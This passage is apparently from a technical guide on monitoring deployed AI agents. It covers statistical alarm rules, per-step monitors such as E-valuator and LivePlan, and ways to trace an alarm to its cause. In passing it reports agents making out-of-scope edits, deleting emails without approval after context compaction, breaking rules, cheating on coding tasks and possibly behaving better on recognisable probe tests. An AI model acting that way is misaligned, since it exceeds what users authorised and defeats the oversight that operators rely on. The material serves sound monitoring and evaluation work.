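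The adaptive versions generally raised the alarm sooner than the fixed monitors at the same nominal false alarm rate. Knowing the change in advance didn't always help a fixed monitor. On the reviews, a fixed monitor that used a written description of the shift to ambiance was still slow, perhaps because the description poorly matched the shift in embedding space.

The yes/no questions also helped to explain the changes. In the clinical notes, the answer to questions about unnecessary content was "yes" for 79% of notes before the update and 60% after. Doctors had also reported that the new drafts were more concise. But the questions may detect something that accompanies the cause rather than the cause itself, so Zhou and colleagues still recommend expert review.

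The evidence on false alarms is weaker for an operator with a large stream. The guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. In simulations with targets of up to 10,000 items between false alarms, calibration sets of 30 or more met the target, but sets of 10 fell short of the 10,000-item target. The stream in the running example reaches 10,000 sessions in only ten days. The calibration set is also fixed, so an error in its average affects every bet and could build up over a longer stream.

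The theory assumes that items are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. Sessions clustered by user or a drifting task mix would violate these assumptions. Zhou and colleagues tested false alarms directly only for the versions without a language model, but they argue that the result carries over because the language model only chooses which features to use. The version with yes/no questions cost a median of $1.64 to $13.59 per stream, for streams of at most 350 items, so it would make sense to run it on a sample of sessions for an agent that has 1,000 a day.

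### Watching many scores at once

An operator may also want to track tool errors, session length, test results and other scores. If it tracks 20 independent scores and each gives a false alarm every 410 days, the operator will get a false alarm about every 20 days.

The simplest correction is to multiply each e-detector's threshold by 20, from 410 to 8,200. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, so this change adds about 1.2 days to detecting a rise from 1.4% to 2.3%.

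Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that any rule with a finite average time to a false alarm conflicts with a common goal in multiple testing, keeping the expected share of false findings low. If no score ever changes, such a rule still eventually gives an alarm, and an operator who reports at that moment will report only false findings. Making the average wait longer doesn't change this.

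The e-d-BH procedure lowers the threshold when several scores show evidence together. With 20 scores, a single score needs to reach 8,200, but if five scores change, each needs to reach only $8{,}200/5 = 1{,}640$. The procedure limits the expected share of false findings in the report in proportion to the expected monitoring time. If the operator's reporting rule takes 30 days on average, the limit is $30/410$, or 7.3%.

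The scores are allowed to depend on one another, which matters because they come from the same sessions. But each e-detector must be valid given the history of *all* the scores. If a rise in tool errors today predicts more out-of-scope changes tomorrow, a detector for out-of-scope changes that is valid given only its own score's history may not be valid given the full history.

### Faster alarms or fewer false ones

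The next table shows how much longer CUSUM takes to detect a rise when it is set to give fewer false alarms. In each column, the rule is tuned to that column's rise. The numbers in brackets are how many more affected sessions occur before the alarm than would be expected at the baseline rate.

| Average time between false alarms | Delay for a rise to 18 a day | Delay for a rise to 23 a day |
|---|---|---|
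| 30 days | 3.8 days (15) | 1.3 days (12) |
| 100 days | 5.7 days (23) | 1.8 days (16) |
| 410 days | 8.3 days (33) | 2.4 days (21) |
| 1,000 days | 9.9 days (40) | 2.7 days (25) |

Making false alarms rarer delays detection only slightly when the change is large. Going from one false alarm a month to one every 410 days delays the alarm for a rise to 23 by about a day, during which users find nine more unwanted edits than usual. For a rise to 18, the delay is four and a half days, during which users find 18 more unwanted edits than usual.

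This follows from a general result. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is roughly

$$\frac{\log(\text{average time to a false alarm})}{I},$$

where $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that each observation provides once the change has happened. In the running example, a day at 2.3% provides about 4.6 times as much evidence as a day at 1.8%.

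The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. A false alarm every month is tolerable if someone only has to read 20 sessions, but if each alarm suspends the agent for every customer, people would probably start to ignore it or turn it off. The operator can set two thresholds on the same CUSUM total, asking a person to look when it crosses the lower one and restricting the agent when it crosses the higher one. If the agent can do serious damage in a single session, an alarm based on a daily rate will be too slow at any threshold, so the operator also needs checks that act before a tool call runs.

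## Monitoring a single long run while it is under way

A long session can run for hours before it counts toward the daily rate, so that rate can't help a user while their session is going wrong. The operator also needs to score each step of a run as it arrives.

The alarm rules for a stream of sessions don't apply directly to a single run. There is no healthy copy of the same run to compare it with, and its steps depend on one another. A normal run also passes through phases, such as searching, editing and testing, so a CUSUM on the share of edits would raise an alarm in every healthy session.

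### Comparing a step with the same phase of earlier runs

The closest substitute for a second copy of the run is a set of earlier runs on similar tasks. Suppose that in the operator's past long runs, 2% of tool calls returned errors during searching, 10% during editing and 40% during testing, where a failed test counts as an error. If 8 of the last 20 calls in the current run failed, that would be normal for testing but very unusual for searching. The operator can estimate how unusual by counting the earlier runs that had an equally bad stretch in the same phase. A formula that assumes calls are independent would be misleading, because errors within a run tend to cluster.

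The agent's own actions determine the phase, though. If an agent starts editing at step 2 without searching, its behaviour might look normal compared with the editing phases of earlier runs. The operator therefore also needs to compare the order and length of the phases with those of earlier runs.

Checking every step also produces more false alarms, because each check is another chance for one. To avoid this, the operator can record the highest score in each harmless earlier run and set the alarm limit so that only, say, 5% of those scores exceed it.

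Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a simpler version that pools all phases. They read the model's internal activations $h_t$ just before each step and measured their distance from the average over successful runs:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each of the $d$ activations. A run's score is its highest $z_t$. On 660 runs of a simulated customer-service agent, the probability that a failed run scored higher than a successful one (the AUC) was 0.787, where 0.5 is chance. Simply counting steps gave 0.716, and a language model acting as judge gave 0.433. Failed runs were longer than successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter on retail tasks, so a limit on length has to be specific to the kind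 of task.

Even the best of these scores would produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. With a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, only 25% of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the score to rank runs for human review. The reference also has to be rebuilt for each new agent, and an operator who rents a closed model can't read its activations.

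### Stopping a run early with E-valuator

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows how to stop a run early while limiting the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. The method starts with a verifier, a judge or specially trained model that scores the run so far after each step. It also needs past runs labelled as successes or failures, but the individual steps don't need labels.

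Half of the past runs serve to train a classifier for each step number. The classifier for step $t$ takes the first $t$ verifier scores and estimates the probability $g_t$ that the run will succeed. If a share $\pi$ of runs normally succeed, the evidence that this run will fail is

$$M_t = \frac{1 - g_t}{g_t} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

For example, if 70% of runs succeed but the estimate for this run has dropped to 20%, then $M_t = 4 \times 2.33 = 9.3$.

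If the probabilities were exact, $M_t$ would be an e-process, and stopping the run when $M_t$ reached 10 would limit false alarms to 10%. Because the classifier only estimates the probabilities, the method instead sets its threshold using the highest value of $M_t$ in each successful run from the other half of the past runs. The calculation includes a margin in case this sample is unrepresentative, which sets a minimum sample size. The minimums below follow from the paper's formula and the way its experiments divide the false-alarm limit between the two sources of error.

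| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs needed to set the threshold |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49 |
| 5% | 116 |
| 1% | 765 |

The method never stops anything if it has fewer runs than this. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled runs in total worked well, while 100 gave noisier results.

The method kept to the false alarm limit on all six sets of maths problems and general or medical questions used to test it. These are the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, with the limit at 40%.

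| Rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score alone | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated evidence with a standard e-process threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

A limit of 40% is very loose. If 10% of an operator's runs failed, then at these rates the operator would stop 78 failing runs and 279 that would have succeeded out of every 1,000 runs. Early stopping suits work that is easy to repeat. On one set of maths problems, it saved 16% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

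The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and the experiments don't include a change in the task mix. In the running example, suppose the monitor wrongly stops 4% of successful short sessions and 24% of successful long ones, and both kinds succeed equally often. If 20% of sessions are long, the false alarm rate is 8%, which meets a 10% limit. If the share of long sessions rises to 40%, the rate rises to 12% and exceeds the limit, although neither kind of session has changed. Separate thresholds for short and long tasks would fix this, provided the operator predicts the length from the user's request and has enough past runs of each kind.

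Recalibration is also difficult because the operator cannot tell whether a stopped run would have succeeded. The operator therefore has to let a random sample of flagged runs continue, at least where that is safe. Very long runs would also be a problem for the method, because the classifier for step 150 takes 150 scores as inputs and few past runs may have lasted that long.

### Checking each step against role, goal and evidence

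A verifier that predicts success may approve a session that fixes the date parser as asked but also rewrites the deployment settings. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) instead describe a monitor that checks whether the agent is still doing the task the user authorised. It tracks the agent's role (what it may do), its goal, and the evidence for its claims and decisions.

Before the run, a language model turns the request into a list of things to complete and what would prove each one complete. After every step, the model fills in a fixed set of fields, such as whether the action fits the role and which item it advances. Fixed formulas do the rest. They convert the fields into deviations from role, goal and evidence, each between 0 and 1, and combine these into one score $u_t$. The score gets an extra increase if all three deviations exceed 0.4. A running total,

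$$s_t = \gamma s_{t-1} + u_t,$$

lets small deviations add up while old ones fade. The monitor raises an alarm when $u_t$ or $s_t$ crosses its limit, or when a fixed rule calls for intervention.

He and colleagues built 248 test runs from 80 tasks in desktop computing, financial analysis and clinical records. Of these runs, 80 were harmless and 81 began normally but drifted from the task. In the other 87, every step looked consistent, but the agent left work undone, relied on weak evidence or carried on after finishing.

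With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filling in the fields, the monitor had an F1 score above 93% on drifting runs in every domain. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of drifting runs caught. At least 95.8% of harmless runs in each domain raised no alarm. With the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, most harmless runs also raised no alarm, but the monitor was weaker on clinical cases that depended on evidence. It had trouble distinguishing an agent that only appeared to check something from one that had completed the check.

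The 87 runs that looked consistent were much harder. Across three domains and three models, the median F1 was 18.2%, ranging from 0% to 98.4%. The best results came from desktop tasks, where the state of the computer usually shows when the work is finished. In financial and clinical lookups, careful checking looks much like pointless checking.

The test runs averaged 7.9 steps. If 4.2% of harmless runs of that length set off an alarm, and the risk per step stayed the same, about 58% of harmless 160-step runs would set one off. An operator would need to set new alarm limits using its own long runs.

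### LivePlan and the expected phases of programming

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor that checks the order and length of the phases in a programming agent's work. The phases of a repair are finding the fault, reproducing it, editing the code and validating the fix. LivePlan adds each proposed step to a graph of the run before the step takes effect, then applies fixed rules.

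The monitor blocks a step when it detects certain patterns, such as submitting a fix without testing it or repeating the same cycle of actions. For other patterns, such as staying in one phase for more than seven steps, it only gives advice. The researchers based the seven-step limit on earlier runs, in which the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent solved the problem and 7.61 when it did not. When a rule applies, the agent receives either a standard message or a suggestion for the next step from a stronger language model.

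The next table gives the share of problems solved on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs.

| Agent's model | No monitor | Stronger model advises every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

On the easier SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan's gains were 5.0 to 11.2 percentage points. The average extra cost over both benchmarks was $0.08 per problem.

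Much of the improvement came from the stronger model's help. LivePlan's rules added 2 to 5 percentage points over advice every five steps. Of the problems the agent had solved alone, it failed 2 to 7 per model with LivePlan, compared with 11 to 17 with regular advice.

Luck may account for part of the gains. Liu and colleagues ran the unmonitored agents twice and kept only the problems that had the same outcome both times. On these problems, LivePlan gained 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points, roughly three fifths of its original gains. The ranking of the methods stayed the same.

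LivePlan is not a selective alarm. It called on the stronger model in 83% to 94% of runs on SWE-bench Pro, although MiniMax-M2.5 solved more than half of the problems unaided. Such frequent alarms are tolerable when each leads to a few sentences of advice, but not when each stops the run. Its rules would also miss the out-of-scope edit in the running example if the agent changed the deployment settings during the editing phase and then ran its tests.

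### The judge's own randomness

Liu and colleagues object to using a language model to decide whether a run is in trouble, because the agent's behaviour already varies between attempts and a judge that also varies adds more instability. They also argue that a model asked both to diagnose a run and to give advice tends to find a problem.

Small random errors add up over a long run. A judge with a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step, independently of the others, would flag 55% of harmless 160-step sessions. If the operator had the judge check each flagged step again and acted only when it flagged the step both times, the operator would act on 0.4% of these sessions, as long as the two errors were independent.

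E-valuator handles the verifier's randomness more generally. It sets its threshold using past runs scored by the same verifier, so the calibration already accounts for that randomness. A noisier verifier catches fewer failures, but false alarms stay within the limit as long as the verifier and the runs don't change. The monitor from He and colleagues limits the randomness by letting the language model only fill in fields. An auditor can then see which field caused an alarm, although the model might fill it in differently next time.

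A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. The judge that Naagarajan and Streif tested labelled 99% of runs as failures. Querying such a judge again would mostly produce the same wrong answer.

### Drift from the goal and lost instructions

An agent may gradually start to pursue something other than its assigned goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Arike and colleagues showing that this can happen over long contexts when the agent is under pressure to depart from its goal. In the newer study's simulated stock trading, recent models held to their goal under such pressure, but they often continued the drift when they took over a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted. This effect depended heavily on the environment. An operator who switches models mid-session should therefore compare the new model's actions with the original request, since the recent history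 may already have drifted from it.

Compaction can remove the conditions attached to a request. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now compact routinely, well before the context is full. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when a message prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. These included 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had lost the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 in which the summary had kept it (8%).

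Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, isolated the cause more directly by giving seven models the same forbidden request with and without compaction. The models never broke the rule with the full history in view, but they broke it in 30% of attempts after compaction. One model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and 0% of the time when the rule was restored to the same summary. Violations rose most for company-specific rules, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for actions that models tend to refuse anyway. The summaries in these tests were deliberately short, so the rates may be lower in other systems.

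Repeated compaction makes agents lose more of their instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. However, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't be why they did.

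Compaction removes some kinds of instructions more often than others. Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of users' instructions in 44 real coding sessions from *SWE-chat*, whereas Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% in their main tests. Wang and colleagues had inserted single instructions into long, mostly unrelated histories, and most of their summaries came from open-weight models. Many of the instructions in the coding sessions described the product itself, and summaries lost only 6% of those. They lost 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, which matter most in the running example.

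The operator can keep these instructions outside the conversation and add them back after every compaction. In Chen's tests this took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0%. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the instructions, and over 90% survived. The operator has to update the stored list when the user changes their mind, or the agent will obey instructions that the user has withdrawn.

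### Cost, delay and blind spots

| Method | Cost | When it can act | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from successful runs | About a millisecond per run, plus access to the model's activations | After any step | Failures that look normal inside the model |
| E-valuator | One verifier score per step and a few hundred labelled runs | After any step; 5.5 steps on average for failing runs on one maths set, with a 30% limit | Failures that the verifier can't recognise |
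| Role, goal and evidence | About one language-model call per step | After any step | Unfinished work with no visible end state |
| LivePlan | Milliseconds for the rules; $0.01 to $0.06 per problem for advice | Before a step takes effect | Wrong edits made in the expected order |
| Instruction check | One check per compaction | Before the agent resumes | Instructions that the agent ignores while it still has them |

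These delays are hard to compare. He et al. count an alarm at any step as a success, so a late alarm scores the same as an early one. In all 244 problems that LivePlan turned from failures into successes, it first intervened in the first third of the run.

Most of these methods need earlier runs or a clear statement of the task. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a measure that needs neither. It estimates how much each message helps predict the next one, after allowing for the message before it. But they could measure the model's side reliably in only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a model, and they have not yet tested whether the measure detects faults.

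In the running example, the coding agent's harness can start with the safeguards that take the least compute. It can store the user's instructions, restore them after each compaction, and check each file's path against the request before an edit takes effect. If the path is outside the expected folders, a judge can examine the step, and the harness can ask the user before going ahead. Most steps then need no judge, and after a false alarm the user only has to answer one question rather than lose the session.

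## Finding the cause of an alarm

After an alarm, the change log usually shows several possible causes. The logging and the judge are worth checking first, because a fault in either would also distort the later tests.

| Possible cause | Check | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Run one parser over old and new raw logs, and compare the totals with a separate record | The totals agree and the rise remains |
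| Judge | Have the current judge rescore items with fixed human labels | It agrees with the labels as well as before |
| Task mix | Weight the new sessions to the old mix | The rise remains |
| Tools and environment | Replay tasks with the old tools and data | The rate stays just as high |
| Harness | Undo the harness changes one at a time | The rate stays just as high |
| Model | Run probe tasks with everything else fixed | Old and new results match over many runs |
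| Memory | Replay tasks with an earlier copy of the agent's notes | The rate is the same with both copies |

Finding one cause doesn't rule out others, because several faults can occur at once. If the agent may be doing serious damage, the operator should first restrict it, then save the logs, notes and files, and then investigate.

Breaking down the rise by version, customer, tool and server can show where to start. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins. Responses in a "Nerdy" personality were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. This pattern led the company to a training reward that favoured creature words. But the habit had also spread to responses without that personality, and it grew again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality.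 A breakdown can therefore point to a cause that also affects groups where the behaviour is less visible.

### Logging faults

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) had to correct the cost results of a comparison between harnesses because the logging software had counted some tokens twice. One harness already included cached tokens in its input count, and the software added them again. The log could therefore show 1,950 input tokens for a run that had 1,000.

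Arjmandi recalculated the costs from the raw record of each turn and compared them with the money that had left the accounts. The totals were within 4% of the spending on OpenAI but 25–29% below the spending on Anthropic, where 58 runs had left no usage record. For out-of-scope edits, the operator could compare the logs with the code project's history of file changes and count the sessions that have no log.

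### Has the judge changed?

As the labelling-error formula showed, a small fall in the judge's specificity can look like a decline in the agent. *Who Drifted* distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the agent using "anchors", a fixed set of items that people labelled before monitoring began. The current judge repeatedly rescores the anchors between new items. Since the anchors and their labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift the average gap between its scores and the labels.

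If the judge gives an anchor the score $y$ and people gave it $h$, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}.$$

One e-process tests whether the judge has become harsher. It compares $g$ with its starting average $g_0$. Each time an anchor is rescored, the e-process multiplies the evidence for a harsher judge by $1 + \lambda(g_0 - g)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. Suppose $g_0$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 1. If the judge gives 0.5 to an item that people scored at 0.7, then $g$ is 0.4 and the evidence grows by a factor of 1.1. Another e-process tests whether the judge has become more lenient.

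A separate monitor checks the scores of new items and raises the main alarm if quality seems to fall. Those scores also fall if the judge becomes harsher, so the main alarm may go off before the anchor alarm. The method therefore attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off first or within a set number of items after the main alarm, and to the system otherwise.

The experiments used chatbot answers and text summaries that people had already rated. Each stream had 1,200 items, and in some streams the judge changed at item 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five items. In one test, a newer and slightly more lenient model replaced the judge. In another, the judge received a stricter scoring prompt. The table compares three detectors on the same anchor scores, with results for answers first and summaries second.

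| Detector | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected the lenient judge | Detected the strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |

The rolling z-test was the fastest of the three, but when run on the answers, it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 streams. With so many false alarms, its detections are weak evidence that it responded to the change. Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms, but only after calibration on 60 unchanged streams, and it usually missed the lenient judge.

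With the strict prompt and a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of those runs the system had also got worse, but the method is designed to report only the judge in that case. An operator who gets this verdict should therefore fix the judge and then check the agent again. Using too few anchors can also lead to a wrong verdict. In a test with an artificial change in the judge, 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the method wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on answers.

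The method also relies on human labels, which can become outdated, and because it pools the anchors, it may miss a change in how the judge scores one kind of task. The experiments didn't include long agent sessions or rare events. In the running example, a fall in specificity from 99% to 98.5% would add about five false flags per 1,000 sessions, but only one among 200 unaffected anchors. If the old judge is still available, the operator could have both judges score several thousand recent sessions and ask people to check any where the judges disagree.

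### Reweighting to the old task mix

When long sessions doubled in the running example, the rate per session rose from 1.4% to 2.3% while the rate per tool call fell slightly. To see whether the task mix explains the rise, the operator can weight the new sessions to the old mix:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{adj}} = \sum_k w_k\, \hat{p}_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of task type $k$ in the baseline and $\hat{p}_k$ is its rate now.

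| | New sessions a day | Affected | Rate now | Share in the old mix | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Long | 400 | 20 | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% | 100% | 1.4% |

The adjusted rate is 1.4%, the same as before, so the adjustment removes the rise. The operator needs more than one day of data to be confident that the agent hasn't changed. If sessions are independent, the adjusted rate has a standard error of 0.32 percentage points after one day and 0.12 after a week.

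Reweighting fails when the agent starts doing a new kind of task. Suppose 100 sessions a day are now database migrations, which the agent never did before, and 8 of them are affected. Migrations have zero weight in the old mix, so the adjusted rate leaves them out, and would even if all 100 were affected. The operator should report these sessions separately and compare their rate with a fixed limit.

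Reweighting also misleads when the agent influenced which tasks arrived. Suppose a new model writes faulty code, and users return the next day with long repair jobs. These jobs raise the share of long sessions and lead to more unwanted edits. Reweighting to the old mix would remove those extra edits from the comparison, although the new model caused them. To check for this, the operator can randomly assign users to the old or new model for a few weeks. If users of the new model start bringing more long tasks than users of the old model, the new model is affecting the mix, and the operator should compare the unadjusted rates.

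The choice of task mix also matters if a change affects some tasks differently from others. In Arjmandi's comparison of two harnesses running Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness had a solve rate 9.0 percentage points lower than a neutral harness on repository tasks, but 23.7 points higher on programming-contest tasks. It would solve more tasks overall in any mix with more than about 28% contest tasks. Arjmandi chose to split the tasks this way after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

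### Replaying old and new combinations

If the model and the tools both changed in the same week, live data may not show which one caused the rise. The operator can replay the same tasks in all four combinations of old and new, keeping the harness and everything else fixed. These rates are invented:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| New model | 1.5% | 2.6% |

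On its own, the new model adds 0.1 percentage points and the new tools add 0.6. If the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 2.1%. The remaining part is

$$2.6 - 2.0 - 1.5 + 1.4 = 0.5 \text{ points}.$$

This part, the interaction, occurs only when both changes are present. It could arise if a tool's default folder had changed and only the new model left the folder blank. There is no single correct way to divide those 0.5 points between the model and the tools, so it is more useful to compare what each fix would achieve. Restoring the old tools would lower the rate by 1.1 points, and restoring the old model would lower it by 0.6.

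Researchers have found that a harness's effect can depend on the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses. With one model, the solve rate in the OpenCode harness was 8 to 9 points lower than in the other two. This deficit was associated with replies that were cut off at a length limit, which OpenCode didn't continue. With another model on a harder set of problems, the solve rate in OpenCode was 14 points higher than in one of the other harnesses. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), one model followed banking rules in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer checked its work and 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. But the evidence that harness effects differed between models was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

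Replays also vary by chance, so the operator needs to rerun the old combination unchanged as a control. Liu and Han found that switching harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes on the 45 hardest tasks, the same median as rerunning the same harness. The operator also shouldn't replay only the sessions that went wrong, because some of them failed by chance and would go better the second time even if nothing had changed.

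Measuring effects on rare events takes a very large number of replays. With 1,000 independent runs of each combination, the 0.5-point interaction would have a standard error of 0.86 points. Reducing that to 0.25 points would take about 12,000 runs of each combination. The operator can save money by replaying only the kinds of task in which unwanted edits are common, but the result then applies only to those kinds.

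### Why live environments are hard to replay

A live session may have sent an email, changed a database or read a web page that no longer exists. Replaying it could repeat any damage or produce different results. Old tasks can also become easier. Liu and Han discarded early runs with web access because the agent had downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of those that used DeepSeek and Qwen models.

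One solution is to give the new model the recorded tool results, which *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls mock replay. This is safe and uses few resources, but if the new model makes a different tool call, the log has no result for it. Mock replay also can't test new tools. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that this kind of replay reproduces only the interactions the harness recorded, not the whole deployed system.

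Another solution is to rebuild the environment. *Trace2Eval* (2026) infers the starting files and installed software from the log, repeats the tool calls and compares their results with the recorded ones. If the results differ, it repairs the environment and tries again. An operator who saves a copy of the files at the start of each session can skip much of this work.

If the environment always responds to the same actions in the same way, the operator can also test a single step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the state before a step, replaces the agent's action and lets the agent continue. As a control, it also replays the original action and lets the agent continue, because a second attempt might succeed by luck. Before changing anything, it checks that the replay reproduces every recorded observation exactly. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*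 (2026) likewise calls for a measured check that a replay matches the original.

To test a harness change that affects only the context, such as a new compaction method, the operator may not need to run any tools. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the earlier steps fixed, changes the context at one decision and samples the model's next action many times with each version. This avoids differences that arise later in the run for unrelated reasons, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have recovered from a bad action.

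A separate replay is needed to test whether the agent's memory caused the alarm. The military report suggests changing the agent's stored notes while keeping the tools and environment the same. Comparing the current notes with a copy from before the alarm is usually more informative than deleting them, because an agent that relies on its notes may do badly without them even if they did not cause the alarm.

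### Probe tasks

With probe tasks, the operator does not have to rebuild past sessions, because they prepare the starting files and success criteria in advance and run the tasks in an isolated environment. Running each task in two setups helps to separate the causes. The first setup keeps the old harness, tools and notes, so a change in its results suggests that the model is the cause. The second uses the current version of everything. If only the second setup's results change, the model alone is probably not the cause.

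Probe tasks should give the agent a realistic chance to go wrong. If the agent makes out-of-scope edits in 1.4% of probe runs, about three runs in 200 will contain them, and a 50% increase would add only one or two more. But if the operator chooses tasks on which the agent makes such edits 30% of the time, the same relative increase, to 45%, would usually be clear from 200 runs before and 200 after.

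The probes also have to reach the same model that users reach. Arjmandi checked each served model's identity before every phase of the study, but found that one check had used a different hosting route from the one used in the study. Asking a model about itself didn't help, because a DeepSeek model gave three different dates for the end of its training data.

An agent may recognise probe tasks as tests if they have invented company names, tiny code projects or the same wording every day. If it then acts more carefully, the rate on probes could stay at 1.4% while the rate for users doubled, so unchanged probe results don't fully rule out the model as the cause. Basing the tasks on real past sessions, with the users' permission, makes them harder to recognise.

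Randomly splitting live sessions between the old and new versions gives stronger evidence, because both versions then face the same kinds of users and neither is in a test that it might recognise. However, the split exposes some users to a version that may be worse, and it only works if the old version is still available.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why users found Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The servers that ran the model had three faults, but the model itself had not changed.

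| Fault | Affected traffic | What hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer contexts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Few requests at first, then a routine load-balancing change that made it worse |
| A server setting made unlikely tokens too probable | Opus 4 and 4.1 on 25–28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | It overlapped with the other faults |
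| A compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | An earlier workaround had masked it, and the same prompt could fail once and then work |

The routing error would barely have shown up in an overall average at first. Suppose a misrouted request was twice as likely to fail, at 20% instead of 10%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise only to 10.08%. But some users were affected much more, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

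Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

User reports of specific symptoms helped engineers tell the faults apart. The server setting, for example, could put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and it didn't affect other companies' platforms. For the compiler bug, engineers built a small test that gave correct results on ordinary processors but not on Google's AI chips. They withdrew the faulty code for Haiku 3.5, and later for Opus 3 after users reported matching problems. They also withdrew it for Sonnet 4, but they never reproduced the bug there, so its effect on that model remains uncertain.

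Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

### Later investigations of coding agents

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints in October 2025 and found no single large cause. The team first moved all employees to the same setup as customers and removed over 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on or off. It then tested possible causes one at a time. It used evaluations to rule out two months of prompt changes and the web search option. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, which the team removed. A bug that affected under 0.25% of sessions had made some answers switch language partway through.

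Some of the decline may have come from changes in how people used the agent. More sessions were using compaction, and evaluations showed that performance fell with each additional compaction in a session. Users were also connecting more tools. Turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady, so a task mix based only on session length would not have shown either change.

Anthropic took over a week to find the bug that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, one of the Claude Code faults of March and April 2026. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a probe task that ran without a break would have missed it. The company found the harmful instruction about brevity by removing lines from the prompt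 one at a time and measuring the effect of each.

Ordinary logs contained signs of a change. Stella Laurenzo independently audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching first towards editing first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms closely match. An operator who tracked the order of actions could have noticed this shift without knowing about any of the three faults, and then compared sessions before and after each harness update.

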